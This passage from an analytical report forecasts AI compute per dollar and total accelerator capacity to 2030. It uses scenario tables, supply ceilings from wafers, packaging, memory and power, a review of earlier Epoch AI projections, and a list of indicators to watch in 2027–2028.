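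2. Separate the gains that can recur from those that can't. Better transistors can supply about 20% a year, or 2.1-fold over four years. At a base rate of 40%, a factor of about 1.9 still has to come from specialised circuits, narrower number formats, lower margins or cheaper chips. If the forecaster can't name a likely source for it, the base rate is too high.
3. Adjust the unit cost for memory, packaging, links and electricity.
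4. Deduct for chips that sit idle and for any fall in the share of peak performance that software achieves.
5. Forecast the number of accelerators separately. It is the smallest number that the supplies of logic, packaging, memory, optical links and power each allow.

Steps 1 to 4 give compute per deployed dollar:

four-year gain = 1.2⁴ × specialisation × margins × memory × packaging and links × electricity × idle time and utilisation

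Each term is a multiplier. A term of 0.9, for example, means that a dollar buys 10% less computing than it otherwise would.

### Three cases

The table applies this formula from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. The three cases are illustrations, not probabilistic forecasts. Each uses inputs chosen to produce a round growth rate, so it shows what would have to happen for that rate to occur.

| Input | Recent rate continues | Longer trend returns | Constraints bite |
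|---|---|---|---|
| Better transistors, 20% a year | 2.07 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| Specialised circuits and narrower formats | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Lower margins or more in-house chips | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Memory prices | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Packaging and links | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Electricity and housing | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Idle time and utilisation | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Four-year gain | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
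| Growth per year | 49% | 36% | 20% |

At constant rates, compute per deployed dollar would grow as follows, with the end of 2026 set to 1:

| End of year | Recent rate continues | Longer trend returns | Constraints bite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2028 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 2029 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 2030 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The recent rate can continue only if designers find another large gain from specialisation. Rubin's reassigned circuits provide a 1.46-fold gain over GB300. Most of that gain falls within the projection because Rubin sales began only in the second half of 2026. Reaching a combined gain of 2.2 would take a further factor of 1.5, the same as GB300 gained from reassigning circuits, and developers would have to use it. Memory prices would also have to fall most of the way back to their earlier level after 2028.

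In the middle case, specialisation improves performance per dollar by a further factor of only about 1.16, and memory stays somewhat more expensive than in 2026. This case's growth of 36% a year is between the 32% implied by data on installed supercomputers and the 40% suggested as a single base rate.

In the constrained case, Rubin's gain is the last large one from specialisation, sellers keep their margins, and the memory shortage lasts through 2030, as SK hynix predicts. Compute per deployed dollar then grows at close to its current pace, which was about 20% a year from GB200 to Rubin.

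Actual growth will be uneven. Higher memory prices will offset part of Rubin's gain in 2027, while larger packages and new memory factories can't help much before 2028. Even if the four-year total matches the fastest case, growth in 2027 could resemble the slowest case.

### Which input matters most

The fastest case ends with 2.4 times as much compute per dollar as the slowest. Dividing each input in the fastest case by the same input in the slowest shows where the difference comes from:

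| Input | Fastest case / slowest case |
|---|---|
| Specialised circuits and narrower formats | 1.47 |
| Lower margins or more in-house chips | 1.20 |
| Memory prices | 1.19 |
| Packaging and links | 1.05 |
| Idle time and utilisation | 1.05 |
| Electricity and housing | 1.03 |

Specialisation has by far the largest effect. The factors in the last three rows multiply to only 1.14, so packaging, optics and power together have less effect than memory prices alone.

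All three cases use the same rate of improvement for transistors, which compounds every year. A rate of 15% a year would give a 1.7-fold gain over four years, and 25% would give a 2.4-fold gain. That difference is almost as large as the one from specialisation, so a forecaster should test both.

### How many accelerators suppliers can deliver

Epoch AI measures total computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak 8-bit throughput, without sparsity, by that of an H100. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e and a Rubin GPU as 8.75.

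By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Of these, about 16 million H100e were in use if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

The total had roughly tripled during 2025, so sales that year were about 13 million H100e. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's latest trend, they would come to about 33 million, bringing the total to about 53 million.

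For 2027, the supply estimates from earlier sections give these ceilings:

| Limit in 2027 | Rubin GPUs | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic wafers | 38 million | 330 million |
| CoWoS packaging | 27 million | 240 million |
| HBM, excluding Micron | 19 million | 170 million |
| New electrical power | 9 million | 80 million |

The power estimate assumes that each GPU needs 2.5 kilowatts and that AI data centre capacity grows by 50% a year from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That growth would add about 22 gigawatts in 2027. If capacity doubled in 2027 instead, the added capacity would power 18 million GPUs, almost the same number as memory allows.

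Optical links have no row because a laser shortage would mainly delay large clusters or make them less efficient, and those effects belong in step 4.

Even with power as the limit, 80 million H100e would be 2.4 times the estimated sales for 2026. Much of that growth comes from how H100e are counted. A Rubin counts for 3.5 times as many H100e as a GB300 but is only 1.6 times as fast in BF16. Total H100e could therefore keep growing at the usual rate in 2027 even if the number of chips fell.

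### Total compute in 2030

Higher spending can increase total compute more than hardware progress does. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

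The next table shows the total H100e sold by the end of 2030 if annual sales grow with both spending and compute per dollar. It starts from the 53 million estimated for the end of 2026 and does not subtract retired chips.

| Growth in compute per dollar | Flat spending | Spending up 30% a year | Spending up 70% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% a year | 450 million | 950 million | 2,200 million |
| 36% a year | 360 million | 720 million | 1,700 million |
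| 20% a year | 270 million | 510 million | 1,100 million |

If compute per dollar slows to 20% a year but spending keeps rising by 70%, total compute still grows 21-fold in four years. If compute per dollar grows by 49% a year but spending stays flat, total compute grows only about eightfold. Rapid data-centre construction is therefore weak evidence that hardware is getting cheaper.

The right-hand column is hard to believe. If spending grew 70% a year from $1 trillion, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI notes that $1 trillion is already almost 1% of the world's economic output.

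Power gives a tighter limit. If data-centre power grows 50% a year and the average efficiency of installed chips improves 26% a year, there would be enough electricity for about 480 million H100e at the end of 2030. The flat-spending column fits within that limit, and the slowest of the cases with 30% spending growth slightly exceeds it. Running 2,200 million H100e would require power to double every year, to nearly 1,000 gigawatts. In 2024, Epoch AI put total US generating capacity at about 1,200 gigawatts.

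A reasonable range for 2030 is therefore about 270 million to 480 million H100e, or 5 to 9 times the total at the end of 2026. The total could be higher if developers can add power faster than 50% a year, but a long power shortage would probably slow spending as well.

### How earlier projections have fared

The 2024 study, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, asked whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. It estimated how large a run each constraint would allow by 2030, measured in total operations (FLOP):

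| Constraint | Supply available | Largest training run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between steps that must run in sequence | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

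The study concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would become a constraint first, followed by chip production.

Some of its assumptions already look cautious. It assumed developers would switch to 8-bit training by 2030, but Epoch AI now says 8-bit formats are widely used for training at major laboratories. It also assumed US data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. They already had about 22 gigawatts at the end of 2025, if the US share of the world's capacity matched its share of AI chips.

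Packaging and then memory ran short before power did, which is not the order the study predicted. Power may become the tightest limit in 2027, so the study's prediction for the end of the decade could still be correct.

Its forecast for training runs is harder to check because developers often keep the size of their runs secret. In September 2026, the largest known run was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, though the true record may be higher. Reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times as much, by the end of 2030 would require growth of about fourfold a year.

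Moving data between chips could limit training runs sooner. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that, with the technology of the time, a three-month run could not efficiently exceed 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because chips would spend more time exchanging data than computing. The 2024 projection is ten times higher and allows runs of up to nine months. Longer runs alone may not explain the difference, so the projection probably also depends on faster links.

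In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu forecast the performance of individual chips. They used data on 1,948 GPUs to relate performance to transistor size and the number of processing cores. They assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at around 0.7 nanometres, and that the number of cores would stop growing once each core had too few transistors to work well. Using their model, they estimated median dates of 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second. They predicted that performance would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second at 32-bit precision.

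It is too early to test those dates, but the forecast is a poor guide to AI hardware because it leaves out tensor cores and stacked dies. In 2022, the H100's ordinary 32-bit units already reached 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second, two-thirds of the lower limit, while its tensor cores were about 15 times as fast in BF16. Most AI work uses tensor cores, so AI hardware could keep improving well after ordinary 32-bit performance stops improving.

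The forecast also gives a limit of 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar over three years. That appears to be a mistake, because a chip performing 10^14 operations per second would do about 10^22 operations in total over three years, and that total still has to be divided by the chip's price. At $10,000 a chip, the limit would be 10^18 to 10^19 operations per dollar. In an online discussion of *Predicting GPU Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu said they had wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate.

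Epoch AI still expects growth in its more recent work but focuses more on the cost of that growth. *AI in 2030* judged that existing trends in compute, investment and energy could continue until 2030. It listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that leading developers could soon be unable to expand their compute faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as total supply.

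That would slow the largest training runs even if compute per dollar kept improving. OpenAI's internal forecast already implies some slowing. The company expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2024 and 2025.

### Common errors

If a memory shortage raises chip prices by 25%, a fixed budget buys 20% fewer chips. A forecaster who lowers both compute per dollar and shipments by 20% counts the shortage twice, and the forecast falls by 36% instead of 20%. A separate cut to shipments is justified only if buyers can't spend the whole budget. Forecasters can avoid double counting by using the smaller of what budgets can buy and what factories can make.

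A forecaster should also average over at least two changes of generation, because a single one can give a misleading growth rate. Rubin has 2.3 times the dense FP4 throughput of GB300, which came out about a year earlier. Four years at that pace would raise throughput per chip almost 30-fold. But much of the gain came from reassigned circuits, and Rubin also costs more per hour.

Peak FP4 figures can overstate progress even from one generation to the next. NVIDIA advertised a fivefold gain from Blackwell to Rubin, but the best estimate of the gain in useful work per dollar is 1.5-fold.

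Total capacity and annual sales grow at different rates too. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Comparing that estimate with the newer figure of 2.5-fold overstates the slowdown, because the newer figure is for chips sold each quarter and starts in 2024, after the surge of 2023.

A projection should allow for delays to announced dates. In its November dashboard, Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, but in an earlier essay it expected the site to open in late 2029 or 2030. The dates may refer to different stages of construction, but a forecast that counted the full capacity in 2028 could be two years early. Some sites grow quickly. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100e in July, and by November it had raised its estimate to 1.5 million.

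### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

Several results due in the next two years would help to show which case is closest:

| When | What to check | Favours the recent rate | Favours constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | Independent accuracy tests of Rubin's sparse FP4 mode | Accuracy holds, so usable throughput can exceed 35 petaflops | Accuracy drops, or no tests appear |
| Late 2027 | HBM contract prices for 2028 | Well below the $3 to $5.50 a gigabit forecast for 2027 | As high or higher |
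| End of 2027 | Average performance per dollar of chips sold, in bit-operations per second | About 3.1 × 10^12 | About 2.0 × 10^12 |
| 2028 | Specifications of NVIDIA's Feynman | A new gain from specialisation of 1.5 or more | Throughput grows only with the number of transistors |
| 2028 | Output from new DRAM factories | Substantial output and falling prices | Delays, or buyers absorb all of it |

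The thresholds for the end of 2027 apply two years of growth at 49% or 20% to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 × 10^12 for late 2025. The middle case would give about 2.6 × 10^12. Epoch's series covers only peak performance and chip prices, so a high value would be weaker evidence than a low one. A high value would become convincing if independent benchmarks showed a similar gain per dollar of total cost.

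The number of dies in Rubin Ultra changes compute per dollar by at most about 10%, though it will probably attract more attention than any of these.

Large data centres are a better test of total compute. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected these sites to reach the following capacities:

| Site | Expected date | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Goodnight | October 2027 | 2.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 3.5 million |
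| Meta's Hyperion | January 2028 | 3.7 million |
| OpenAI's Stargate UAE | January 2028 | 2.0 million |
| Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle | March 2028 | 1.7 million |

The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would grow from 1.5 million H100e in November 2026 to about 6 million in January 2028, well above anything on the list. Unless developers expand their plans, growth in the largest sites would therefore slow even if every project finished on time.

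The power record has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Together the two trends imply computing per megawatt at the largest sites has risen by about 40% a year. If the sites open on schedule but hold fewer H100e than expected, late or disappointing chips are the likely cause. If chip sales keep rising while the sites open late, more chips will sit idle, and the loss from waiting will exceed the 3% to 8% allowed for idle time and utilisation in the three cases.
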